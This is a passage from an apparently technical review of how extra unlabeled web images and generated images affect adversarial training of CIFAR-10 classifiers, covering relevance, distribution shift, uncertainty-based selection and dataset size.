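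The data at the "100% relevant" end of the scale is only about 90–95% relevant by the paper's own estimate, and many of the images selected as frogs and deer show neither animal.

Irrelevant images did more harm to stability training than to adversarial training. Stability training replaces the attack with random noise so that randomized smoothing can certify the classifier afterwards. When 0% or 20% of the extra images were relevant, the certified results were worse than with no extra images. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but a pool that is safe for adversarial training may be harmful for noise-based certified training.

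The extra data probably did not harm adversarial training because half of every batch still consisted of labeled CIFAR-10 images. In the Gaussian model, the final weights come only from the extra data, so completely irrelevant data would produce a useless classifier.

### Candidates of the right class that look different

The people who labeled CIFAR-10 rejected line drawings and images with more than one instance of the object. Web images of the same ten classes haven't been screened this way, and Uesato and colleagues measured how much this reduces the gain from unlabeled data when labels are scarce. They kept 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and added 32,000 unlabeled ones, either from the rest of CIFAR-10 or from a set of 200,000 Tiny Images selected by search keyword and classifier confidence.

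The web images gave 48.6% robust accuracy, about 5.5 points less than the CIFAR-10 images but 16.2 points more than TRADES with the 4,000 labels alone. This is about three quarters of the gain from the CIFAR-10 images. Some of the web images will have been irrelevant and not just unusual, so the test doesn't separate these two kinds of distance. The result may also slightly overstate the value of the web images, because the confidence filter used a classifier pretrained on CIFAR-10, and one trained on only the 4,000 labels would have been worse.

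SVHN allows a cleaner test because all of its extra images show digits. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed the labels from these images and added Gaussian noise at four strengths to move them away from the training distribution. The noisy images still improved robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but the gain shrank as the noise grew. Some of this decline may come from wrong pseudo-labels, because a classifier trained on clean digits will mislabel more of the noisy ones.

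Deng and colleagues also built a pool with almost no curation. They searched Bing for keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes and collected 500,000 images within hours, a set they call Cheap-10. The labels predicted by a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched the keywords for 68% of the images. Using essentially the robust self-training recipe, they reached 58.8% robust accuracy, 3.4 points more than the published TRADES model. That is about half the gain Carmon and colleagues got from their 500,000 selected images with the same network architecture. The comparison is rough because the two papers used similar but not identical attacks.

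### How far is too far

Deng and colleagues also have theorems on how much shift self-training can withstand. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the centres of two classes in the real data, and $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$ their centres in the pool. The distance that matters is the larger displacement, relative to the gap between the two classes in the pool:

$$d_\nu=\frac{\max\big(\|\tilde\mu_1-\mu_1\|,\;\|\tilde\mu_2-\mu_2\|\big)}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}$$

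If $d_\nu$ is below some constant no larger than 1/4, a fixed number of labels and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$ unlabeled examples bring the robust error down to 1%. Up to logarithmic factors, that many unlabeled examples is no more than the number of labeled examples from the right distribution that any method needs without unlabeled data. The result also holds for non-Gaussian classes if extreme values are rare enough.

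The geometry of the two classes makes the constant plausible. The final classifier puts its boundary halfway between the pool's two centres, so each centre is half the gap between them from the boundary. If a real centre is less than a quarter of the gap from its counterpart in the pool, it stays on the correct side, more than a quarter of the gap from the boundary. If it is half the gap away, the boundary can run through the middle of the real class, and an attacker can then push nearly all of that class across. Since the two classes are equally common, the robust error is then close to 50%.

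Their negative theorem is consistent with this. Among all pools with $d_\nu\ge 1/2$, the worst gives a robust error of at least 49%. The theorem concerns only the worst pool, so it leaves open how many pools at that distance are harmful.

Another of their theorems shows that some shifts are harmless. Suppose every coordinate of the real centres is $\pm2\varepsilon$ and every coordinate of the pool's centres is $\pm\varepsilon$, with the same signs. Then $d_\nu$ is exactly 1/2, yet for large $d$ and large pools the shifted examples give a robust error no higher than the same number of unshifted ones, and in simulations the error was lower. The strongest attack shrinks each coordinate of a real centre from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, so the pool's classes lie exactly where an attacker would push the real ones. They are closer together than the real classes but still differ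 along the same line. The case is artificial, but it shows that the direction of a shift can matter more than its size.

A pool can be useful even if its classes differ in a different direction from the task's classes. Deng and colleagues consider two domains whose classes differ in the same $m$ of $d$ coordinates, but by different amounts. In their example, eyes, ears and body shape help to distinguish breeds of both cats and dogs, but with different weights. Their algorithm uses the pool only to find out which coordinates matter, then discards the others and trains on the labeled data. The number of labeled examples needed then grows with $\sqrt m$ instead of $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike robust self-training, this method doesn't need to give the pool's images the right label for the task, so the result doesn't support adding dog images to a cat dataset under cat labels.

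### Wrong class proportions

In theory, the wrong mix of classes does the least harm. Carmon and colleagues note that their guarantee for self-training holds whatever the class proportions are. Their model is symmetric, with one class centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$, so a pool with only one class would be enough. Real classes lack this symmetry, and more photographs of dogs give a classifier little information about frogs.

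Deng and colleagues' guarantee holds without this symmetry and allows unequal class proportions, provided that neither class is nearly absent. Their procedure averages each pseudo-class separately, so a large class cannot outweigh a small one. Neural network training lacks this protection because the loss weights each class by its number of examples.

The usual precaution is to take the same number of candidates for each predicted class, as Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both did. This balances the pseudo-labels but not necessarily the true classes. If many of the 50,000 images labeled "frog" are not frogs, the pool has too few frogs and too many irrelevant images, concentrated under a single label.

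### Bounding the loss from distance

The measure $d_\nu$ requires the class centres, and it ignores every other difference between two distributions. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, have a bound that applies to any classifier and any pair of distributions with the same class proportions. They define the robustness of a classifier $h$ as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that $h$ misclassifies:

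$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\ne y}\|x'-x\|\Big]$$

An input that $h$ already gets wrong counts as zero. Their distance between the real distribution $D$ and the pool's distribution $\tilde D$ is the conditional Wasserstein distance, $\mathrm{cwd}$. For each class, it pairs the real images with images from the pool so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible, and then it averages over the classes. The theorem is

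$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Each real image $x$ is paired with an image $\tilde x$ of the same class. Changing $x$ into $\tilde x$ and then moving to the misclassified point nearest $\tilde x$ fools the classifier, so the misclassified point nearest $x$ can't be further away than the total length of this path. Averaging over all pairs gives one side of the bound, and swapping the roles of the two distributions gives the other.

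If a classifier is trained only on the pool, its robustness on real data is at least its robustness on the training examples minus two penalties, one for having finitely many examples and one for the shift between the pool and real data. Adding more images from the same generator reduces only the first penalty. A large pool can still give better robustness than a smaller set of real images, because the first penalty is so large in adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues trained one network only on a million generated images, and it reached 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% from training on the 50,000 real images.

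The theorem is a useful guide to what to look for, but it doesn't give usable numbers for photographs. Nobody has the full distributions, and two finite sets of photographs look far apart even if they come from the same source, because any two different photographs of cats differ by much more than 8/255 in some pixel. The bound also concerns average distance, whereas robust accuracy counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under any perturbation within one fixed budget.

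A shift of a given size does less harm when the classes are far apart. Deng and colleagues show that if the Wasserstein distance is at most $\tau$ for each class, then $d_\nu\le\tau/\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|$. The same pool may therefore be close enough for telling cats from trucks but too far away for telling cats from dogs.

### Measuring distance with classifiers and with FID

Since $\mathrm{cwd}$ is so hard to estimate, Sehwag and colleagues replace it with a test that a neural network can carry out. They train a discriminator, a classifier that tells real images from generated ones. An ordinary discriminator is no use here, since even a four-layer network had nearly 100% accuracy against every generator they tried. They therefore let an attacker perturb both kinds of image and train the discriminator to withstand it. As the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls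 towards 50%, which is guessing, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under attack. To see the link with transport, take a real and a generated image that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, where no discriminator can tell which is which. Only pairs further apart than $2\varepsilon$ can keep the accuracy above 50%, and adding this up over all budgets gives $\mathrm{cwd}\ge4\,\mathrm{ARC}$.

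The inequality implies that a generator with a large ARC is far from the training distribution, but it does not give the more useful guarantee that a generator with a small ARC is close. The discriminator also doesn't use class labels, so a generator that produced perfect images of cats and dogs but swapped their labels would have an ARC of zero.

The more common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and compares the means $m$ and covariances $C$ of the resulting features:

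$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. FID is cheap and needs no adversarial training, but it has the same blindness to labels, and it ignores everything about the features except their means and covariances. Inception was also not trained to resist attacks, so its features may miss differences that matter for robustness.

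Sehwag and colleagues compared ARC and FID on seven generators for CIFAR-10. For each generator, they adversarially trained a classifier on a million generated images alone. They then ranked the generators by the classifiers' robust accuracy on real test images, which ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%. ARC reproduced the ranking exactly. FID was off by 1.7 places on average, and two other common measures did no better. The generator with the best FID, 2.92, came second, eight points behind one with an FID of 3.17. The generator with the worst FID, 12.96, came third, almost ten points ahead of one with an FID of 4.30.

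The result covers only seven generators on one dataset, and the ranking comes from training without any real images, which is not how people normally use generated data. It is still enough to rule out choosing a generator for adversarial training by small differences in FID. ARC also requires a separate adversarial training run for every generator and every budget, so with only a few generators to choose from, training the classifier on each and measuring its robust accuracy directly may take no more compute.

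### Shifts in the average and shifts in variety

A single distance also doesn't show what kind of shift a pool has. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a shift in the mean, where the average generated image of a class differs from the average real one, from a shift in the covariance, where the generated images vary in different ways or by different amounts than the real ones. The analysis covers ordinary training, not adversarial training. It treats one class at a time and fits a linear regression to a mix of real and generated examples, with the same true relation between inputs and outputs in both.

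When training uses both real and generated data, the test error in the limit of many dimensions and many examples depends on the covariances $\Sigma_t$ of the real data and $\Sigma_s$ of the generated data, but not on either mean. For a fixed total amount of variation, measured relative to the real data, the error is lowest when $\Sigma_s$ is proportional to $\Sigma_t$. Rezaei and colleagues prove this when there are more examples than dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, their proof covers only real data that varies equally in all directions.

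Training on generated data alone brings the means back. The error is then proportional to

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{-1}\big)+\text{a term that depends on both means}$$

If the two covariances have the same main directions, the trace is the sum, over those directions, of the real variance divided by the generated variance. A direction in which the generated images have half the variance of the real ones counts twice as much as one in which the variances are equal. Too little variety in the generated images therefore raises the error, while extra variety lowers it. The same is true in the mixed case.

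This may explain part of the gap between theory and practice for shifted data. In the theorems of Deng and colleagues, the outcome depends entirely on the displaced centres, but the final classifier learns from the pool alone. Their experiments, like those of Carmon and colleagues, fill half of each batch with real images, which could correct much of a shift in the average. The two theories are too different to settle this, because displaced centres move the boundary between classes, and the regression has no such boundary. The regression result also requires that the real set not be too small compared with the generated one, so it gives little assurance for the largest runs of Huang and colleagues, which used a thousand generated images for every real one.

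Rezaei and colleagues turned the result into a selection method. Starting from an empty set, they repeatedly add the generated image that brings the covariance of the selection closest to that of the real images. They compute the covariances from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In one experiment, they had 200 real CIFAR-10 images per class and selected 800 from a generated pool whose variety was deliberately uneven. Clean accuracy was 44.4% without generated images, 49.4% with a random selection and 54.0% with covariance matching. Choosing the images closest to the average real image gave 50.0%, hardly better than random selection.

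The advantage of covariance matching over closeness to the average depends on the pool. With images from three text-to-image generators, the two methods reached 54.5% and 53.5% respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs.

All these results are for clean accuracy, and whether matching covariances also helps adversarial training is an open question. It may not help, because FID also compares covariances in the features of a network that was not trained to withstand attacks, and FID fails to rank generators for robustness. Selected data with the right variety in CLIP's features could still lack the variety that a robust classifier needs.

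## Selecting from an unlabeled corpus by classifier uncertainty

A general web corpus contains few images of any one task's classes. In 80 Million Tiny Images, the usual corpus for CIFAR-10, only about one image in forty came from a search for one of the ten classes or a specific kind, such as "beagle" for the dog class. To find usable images, researchers run an ordinary classifier over the corpus and keep the images it classifies with the highest confidence.

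Filtering by confidence alone works poorly because a classifier can label a teapot as a truck with very high confidence. The two best-known procedures therefore also check whether each image belongs to the task. Adding a few hundred thousand images chosen this way raises robust accuracy. Beyond that number, the corpus has too few images of some classes, and adding more images helps little or hurts.

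### Four measures of uncertainty

A classifier with $C$ classes gives an image the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$, which add up to 1. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. Three common scores need nothing else:

$$\text{confidence}=p_{(1)},\qquad \text{entropy}=H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c,\qquad \text{margin}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one class has all of it and $\log C$ when every class has the same share. An uncertain prediction has low confidence, high entropy or a small margin, but the three scores can disagree about which of two images is the more uncertain. Here are three predictions for a task with the classes cat, dog and truck:

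| Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Confidence | Entropy (at most 1.10) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.25 |

All three scores rank the first prediction as the most certain. Confidence gives the other two predictions the same score, but entropy ranks the third as more uncertain than the second, while margin ranks the second as far more uncertain. The scores could not disagree like this with only two classes, because the larger probability would determine the smaller one, and so all three scores.

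The second image is a cat or a dog and almost certainly not a truck. It probably lies near the cat-dog boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. The third image looks somewhat like a cat, but the classifier gives every class some probability, so it may be an odd picture or show something else. Margin is the better score for finding images near a boundary, and entropy is better for finding images that fit no class well.

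Some researchers compute the margin from the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) defines it as the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. An unlabeled image has no known correct class, so the pseudo-label must replace it, and the margin can then never be negative. The paper uses the margin to pick out the images in each training batch that are worth attacking, which avoids running PGD on the rest, and not to select images from an unlabeled corpus.

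The maximum entropy of a prediction over $C$ classes is $\log C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred, so an entropy cut-off should scale with the number of classes. *Improving Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning via Entropy-Weighted Confidence Integration of Anchor-Positive Pairs* (2026) sets the cut-off at a fixed fraction of $\log C$. The method, which is for ordinary training, uses both confidence and entropy. Images above a confidence threshold get a pseudo-label. Images below it can still be paired with labeled images if their entropy is low enough, and the rest get only a small weight.

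The fourth measure, disagreement, requires several classifiers, for example networks that start from different random weights. A simple version is the share of networks that do not vote for the most popular class. A finer one compares the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ with the average entropy of the $K$ separate predictions:

$$\text{disagreement}=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big(p^{(k)}\big)$$

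Suppose two networks both output the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for an image. Their average is also (0.5, 0.5), and their disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. If one network instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each has 100% confidence on its own. The average is unchanged, but the disagreement is 0.69, the maximum for two classes.

This measure requires $K$ training runs and $K$ passes over the corpus. The training takes much less time than adversarial training because these are ordinary classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 in 55 minutes on a single graphics processor, so five would take less than five hours, compared with 28.5 hours for adversarial training with 500,000 extra images in their set-up. Classifiers that agree can still be wrong, since networks trained on the same images can share the same mistakes. The well-known selections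 from Tiny Images all used a single classifier.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar images

If a classifier is well calibrated, its predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Its confidence would then estimate the chance that a pseudo-label is correct, so it could be used to select images. But good calibration on CIFAR-10 test images does not show that the classifier is well calibrated on images outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as teapots.

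Part of the problem is the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (12, 7, 6) and (2, −3, −4) both give the first class 99.1%. A network might produce the first set for a clear photograph of a truck and the second for a teapot, which has weak evidence for "truck" and even weaker evidence for the other classes. The softmax discards this difference in total evidence. Entropy and margin use the same probabilities, so they can't distinguish the two images either.

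Training makes this worse. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy by enlarging its logits. Doubling the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises the confidence from 79% to 96% without changing the predicted class. Because the training set contains no teapots, the loss doesn't penalize the network for being equally confident about them.

Ghosh and colleagues look for uncertain images without using the network's final probabilities, partly because of overconfidence. They cluster the features from the network's second-to-last layer with k-means, then measure each image's distance $d_1$ to the nearest cluster centre and $d_2$ to the second nearest. The difference $d_2-d_1$ is in effect a margin computed from features, and a small value means that the image lies between two clusters.

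This score can't detect irrelevant images either. If an image moves away from both centres in a direction perpendicular to the line between them, $d_2^2-d_1^2$ stays the same while $d_1+d_2$ grows, so $d_2-d_1$ shrinks. An irrelevant image far from every cluster, such as a teapot, can therefore score like an image on a boundary. This matters less for Ghosh and colleagues, who applied the score to a pool that others had already filtered for relevance.

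A more direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "none of these". The probability of "truck" then has two factors:

$$p(\text{truck}\mid x)=p(\text{relevant}\mid x)\times p(\text{truck}\mid x,\ \text{relevant})$$

A ten-way classifier estimates only the second factor, because it treats every image as belonging to one of its classes. If that factor is 95% for the teapot and an eleven-way classifier gives the image a 2% chance of being relevant, the score for "truck" falls to 1.9%, and the teapot drops far down the ranking. The extra class works only if its training images resemble the irrelevant images in the pool, which is easy to arrange when both come from the same corpus.

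### Searching Tiny Images with an eleven-way classifier

The corpus consists of 79,302,017 colour images, which its creators collected by entering about 75,000 words into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. The search words are only weak labels: Carmon and colleagues found that even a word that also occurs in CIFAR-10 is only loosely related to whether the image shows one of the ten classes. They ignored the words when ranking candidates and proceeded as follows:

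1. Remove every image that is too similar to a CIFAR-10 test image. This leaves 65,807,640 candidates.
2. Build a training set with eleven classes. The first ten are the CIFAR-10 training images, and the eleventh is a random million Tiny Images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.
3. Train a Wide ResNet, the same type of network as the final classifier, to tell the eleven classes apart.
4. Run it over all the candidates and keep, for each of the ten classes, the 50,000 images with the highest probability for that class.

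Step 1 is necessary because the corpus contains the CIFAR-10 test images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 would rank many of them highly and label them correctly, so the robust network would train on images later used to test it. Carmon and colleagues remove any image whose Euclidean distance from a test image is below 2,000, with pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255. Two images at that distance differ by about 36 levels in a typical value, so the rule is strict. It removes 13.5 million images, about 1,350 for each test image. Most of these are probably plain, low-contrast pictures, which are close to many others by this measure, rather than copies. Losing a sixth of the corpus is acceptable because it keeps the test images out of the training data.

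Leaks of this kind can distort a comparison of selections, because they can raise robust accuracy by as much as the gain from many changes to the selection. Uesato and colleagues at first removed only exact duplicates from their version of the pool. When they also removed near-duplicates, robust accuracy fell by roughly 0.5 to 2 points in all their experiments.

In step 3, each batch contains 128 CIFAR-10 images, about 13 per class, and 128 images from the eleventh class. Carmon and colleagues give the eleventh-class images a tenth of the weight, so that all eleven classes count about equally. Late in training the network became worse at telling the two sources apart, so they kept an earlier version that did so with 93.8% accuracy. They chose that version partly using CIFAR-10 test images, which is also a leak, but a minor one because it affects only which extra images the robust network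 trains on.

The 93.8% accuracy was measured on a test in which half of the images came from CIFAR-10, whereas nearly all the images in the corpus are irrelevant. If the classifier wrongly accepts 6.2% of irrelevant images, it accepts about four million, which is probably several times the number of relevant images in the whole corpus. Keeping every image that the classifier assigns to one of the ten classes would therefore produce a mostly irrelevant pool. The procedure works because it keeps only the top 0.8% of the candidates, so the ranking has to be good at the top, but the probabilities can be far off.

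The eleventh class is also slightly contaminated. Carmon and colleagues drew it from images that share no search word with CIFAR-10, which excluded only about 590,000 images in the corpus. Uesato and colleagues found about two million images whose search words name one of the ten classes or a specific kind of it, so at least 1.4 million of these remained in the pool, or about 18,000 in the million images that Carmon and colleagues used. Some of those 18,000 must show real dogs or ships, which the classifier learned to reject.

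The random sample that Carmon and colleagues printed has obvious wrong images among the frogs and deer, and the search words suggest why. Of the two million images with relevant words, about a million came from searches for dogs and only about 50,000 from searches for deer or frogs. Selecting the best 50,000 dogs therefore uses a small part of the supply, but selecting 50,000 frogs probably uses all of it and fills the remaining places with whatever looks most like a frog. If the irrelevant images, which make up 5–10% of the set, were all in these two classes, a quarter to a half of the images in those classes would be wrong.

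Carmon and colleagues deliberately left these errors in place because a somewhat noisy pool is closer to what other applications would have. They also wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they did not select data with a better network than the one they used for the final classifier.

### Filtering by search word first

Uesato and colleagues filter images for relevance by their search words, so they need no eleventh class. For each CIFAR-10 class, they list its more specific terms in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning, and keep the images that came from searches for those terms. A ten-way classifier with 96.0% test accuracy then gives each image a probability for the class of its search word. They discard images with a probability of 0.5 or less and take the highest-ranked of the rest in each class.

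Unlike confidence, which is the classifier's highest probability for any class, this score depends on the search that found the image. An image from a search for "beagle" gets the classifier's probability for "dog", even if the probability for "cat" is higher. A high score therefore requires the search word and the classifier's prediction to agree. Searches and classifiers make different kinds of mistake, so a teapot that the classifier labels as a truck is unlikely to have also come from a search for trucks.

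| | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test for near-duplicates | distance between pixel values | distance between GIST descriptors, which summarise an image's rough layout |
| Images lost as near-duplicates | 13.5 million | about 1 million |
| Relevance filter | eleventh class | search word |
| Images left to rank | 65.8 million | about 2 million |
| Score | probability of the class among eleven | probability of the search word's class among ten |
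| If a class runs short | less certain images fill the quota | copies of selected images fill the quota |

The search-word filter takes little compute, but it discards every relevant image that came from an unrelated search, such as a dog in a picture found under "sofa". This is a problem for rare classes. In Uesato and colleagues' largest set, some classes had fewer than 50,000 images above 0.5, so they duplicated images at random to keep the classes equal in size. The set's total of 500,000 images therefore includes repeats.

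The published results do not show which selection procedure is better. Under the same 20-step attack, the best models from the two groups are within about one point of each other in robust accuracy, but the groups used different networks, losses and batch sizes. Carmon and colleagues concluded that these differences make it impossible to tell which of the two losses is better, and the same applies to the selection procedures.

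### How many images to keep

Adding more images gives the network more to learn from, but each added image ranks lower than the ones before it and is less likely to be relevant. Uesato and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both tested how many images to add. They took the same number of images for each class and evaluated the networks with strong attacks. The two halves of the table are not comparable because the networks and losses differ.

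| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Uesato and colleagues** | | |
| none (published TRADES model) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| **Gowal and colleagues** | | |
| none | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |
| 500,000 selected by Carmon and colleagues | 90.93% | 58.41% |

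Uesato and colleagues got their best result with 200,000 extra images. With 500,000, the network did worse than one trained with no extra data. This drop would not have been visible under a weaker attack of 20 gradient steps, where the network with 500,000 extra images reached 58.04%, about a point above TRADES. Under that attack, the network with 200,000 appeared to gain five points, but it gained less than one under the strong attack.

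Gowal and colleagues gained 1.83 points of robust accuracy by going from 200,000 to 500,000 images. They describe increasing the number to a million as detrimental, but the loss was only 0.23 points. When they trained the same network ten times on the images of Carmon and colleagues, the results varied by about 0.25 points either way. It is safer to conclude that robust accuracy had stopped rising by 500,000 images.

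Their own 500,000 images beat those of Carmon and colleagues by 0.71 points, which is more than this variation. Gowal and colleagues call their selection process identical except for the classifier, but they describe that classifier as a standard CIFAR-10 one and do not mention an eleventh class. If it had only ten classes, the extra class is less important than the argument for it implies. The two sets also differ in their pseudo-labels, so the gain could come from better pseudo-labels instead. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would run the same selection with and without the eleventh class.

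The best size differs between the two groups partly because they had different numbers of images to choose from. Uesato and colleagues had only two million images left after the search-word filter, half of them from searches for dogs. Their larger sets had to include images of deer and frogs that barely passed the 0.5 threshold, and then duplicates. Gowal and colleagues could rank nearly the whole corpus, so they could build larger sets before running out of good candidates.

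Irrelevant images are unlikely to fully explain the drop at 500,000, although Uesato and colleagues blame them for it. Clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points, whereas 500,000 random images did no harm in the experiment of Carmon and colleagues. Labeled and extra images had equal total weight in both experiments, so the mix does not explain the difference either. Uesato and colleagues also report that their networks underfitted on the larger sets, meaning that robust accuracy was low even on the training images. With 200,000 extra images, increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%. They report no deeper network with 500,000 images, so part of the drop may have come from a network that was too small or a training schedule that did not suit the larger set.

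The length of training also limits the benefit of a large set. Gowal and colleagues used the same number of steps for every size, so the network trained on each image in the largest set only about ten times. A longer run might have favoured that set of a million images. Carmon and colleagues suspected that their own training was also too short to benefit fully from larger sets, and they did not try more than 500,000 images. They expected that going further would take more steps and perhaps a larger network, and they doubted that the corpus held many more relevant images in balanced classes.

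Carmon and colleagues also trained on random subsets of their 500,000 images. Every subset is about equally relevant, so comparing them isolates the effect of quantity from that of quality. More images nearly always helped, with diminishing returns. The exception was a subset of 40,000, which gave lower robust accuracy than no extra data. They suspect that their training settings didn't suit such a small set.

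The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of how bad the additional images have to be before they do harm. There, a pool of $\tilde n$ images with relevant share $\alpha$ is worth $\alpha^2\tilde n$ clean ones. If the first 500,000 images have relevant share $\alpha_1$ and the next 500,000 have $\alpha_2$, the larger set is worse only when

$$2\left(\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}\right)^2<\alpha_1^2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad \alpha_2<(\sqrt2-1)\,\alpha_1\approx0.41\,\alpha_1$$

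With $\alpha_1$ between 90% and 95%, the second half million would have to be less than about 40% relevant. This is plausible for frogs and deer, but much less so for dogs. Equal quotas are therefore questionable when the corpus has many more relevant images for some classes than for others, since the same cut-off can be too early for one class and too late for another. Checking a sample of the images just above the cut-off in each class takes a few minutes and would reveal the worst cases.

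### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer properly repeat these selections from the original source. In the summer of 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took 80 Million Tiny Images offline after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels, as well as offensive pictures. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits their study with the withdrawal. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) quotes the creators as saying that the dataset will not return and asking researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. The slurs came from the automatic collection process, which used WordNet nouns as search terms. The creators decided against cleaning the dataset manually because there are too many images and they are too small for people to recognise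 reliably.

Subsets of the corpus remain in use, including CIFAR-10 itself. Carmon and colleagues published their 500,000 images, and Ghosh and colleagues still use them as the external pool for CIFAR-10 in a paper accepted for a 2026 conference. This set has become a fixed benchmark. Researchers can choose among its images or relabel them, but they can't go back to the corpus for better ones.

In other fields, an unlabeled corpus may need no relevance filter. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 852 labeled images from one collection and 5,910 unlabeled images from another. Every candidate was a chest X-ray, so there were no irrelevant images to remove, although 73% of the unlabeled pool was positive, compared with half of the labeled set.

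For CIFAR-10, generated images have largely replaced the web corpus. Ghosh and colleagues used a million generated images alongside the earlier 500,000 web images, and they report that the best method on the RobustBench leaderboard uses a few hundred million.

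## Generating extra data and filtering it

To replace the web corpus, researchers train a generative model on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, generate millions of new images with it, and add them to the adversarial training data. Between 2020 and 2024, the best robust accuracy without outside images rose from 57% to 74% because of better generators, more images, larger networks and longer training. The runs that set records in 2021 and 2023 did not filter their images by confidence. Filtering can remove bad images made by a weak generator, but it can also remove variety that the classifier needs.

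### How a generator can help without new information

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about cats or trucks beyond what CIFAR-10 contains. It can still help because plain adversarial training uses that information poorly.

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, show this with linear regression. The inputs $x$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the output is $\theta_0^\top x$ plus noise. Without an attacker, the best weights are $\theta_0$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. Against an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget, the best weights are

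$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where $\lambda>0$ depends on the budget. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this multiplies the weight of a coordinate with variance $s$ by $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, a coordinate with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%. A small perturbation can imitate a large natural change in a coordinate that varies little, so a robust model relies less on such coordinates.

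A robust learner therefore has to estimate $\Sigma$ as well as $\theta_0$. Since $\Sigma$ depends only on the inputs, unlabeled inputs help, and generated ones can too if the generator has a correct assumption built in. In another of their examples, coordinates that are far apart are nearly uncorrelated, and a generator that uses this fact gives a more accurate estimate of $\Sigma$ than one computed from the raw sample. Plain adversarial training has no simple way to use this assumption, but it can train on the generator's samples. Image generators probably help for a similar reason, because their architecture builds in assumptions about how nearby pixels relate.

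### Crude images from a Gaussian

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, tested how realistic the images have to be by using an extremely simple generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they used principal component analysis to reduce the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each. They fitted a Gaussian to these numbers, drew 100,000 samples from it and converted them back into images. The resulting million images were diverse but extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62. The researchers did not filter the images, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier that had 95.68% test accuracy.

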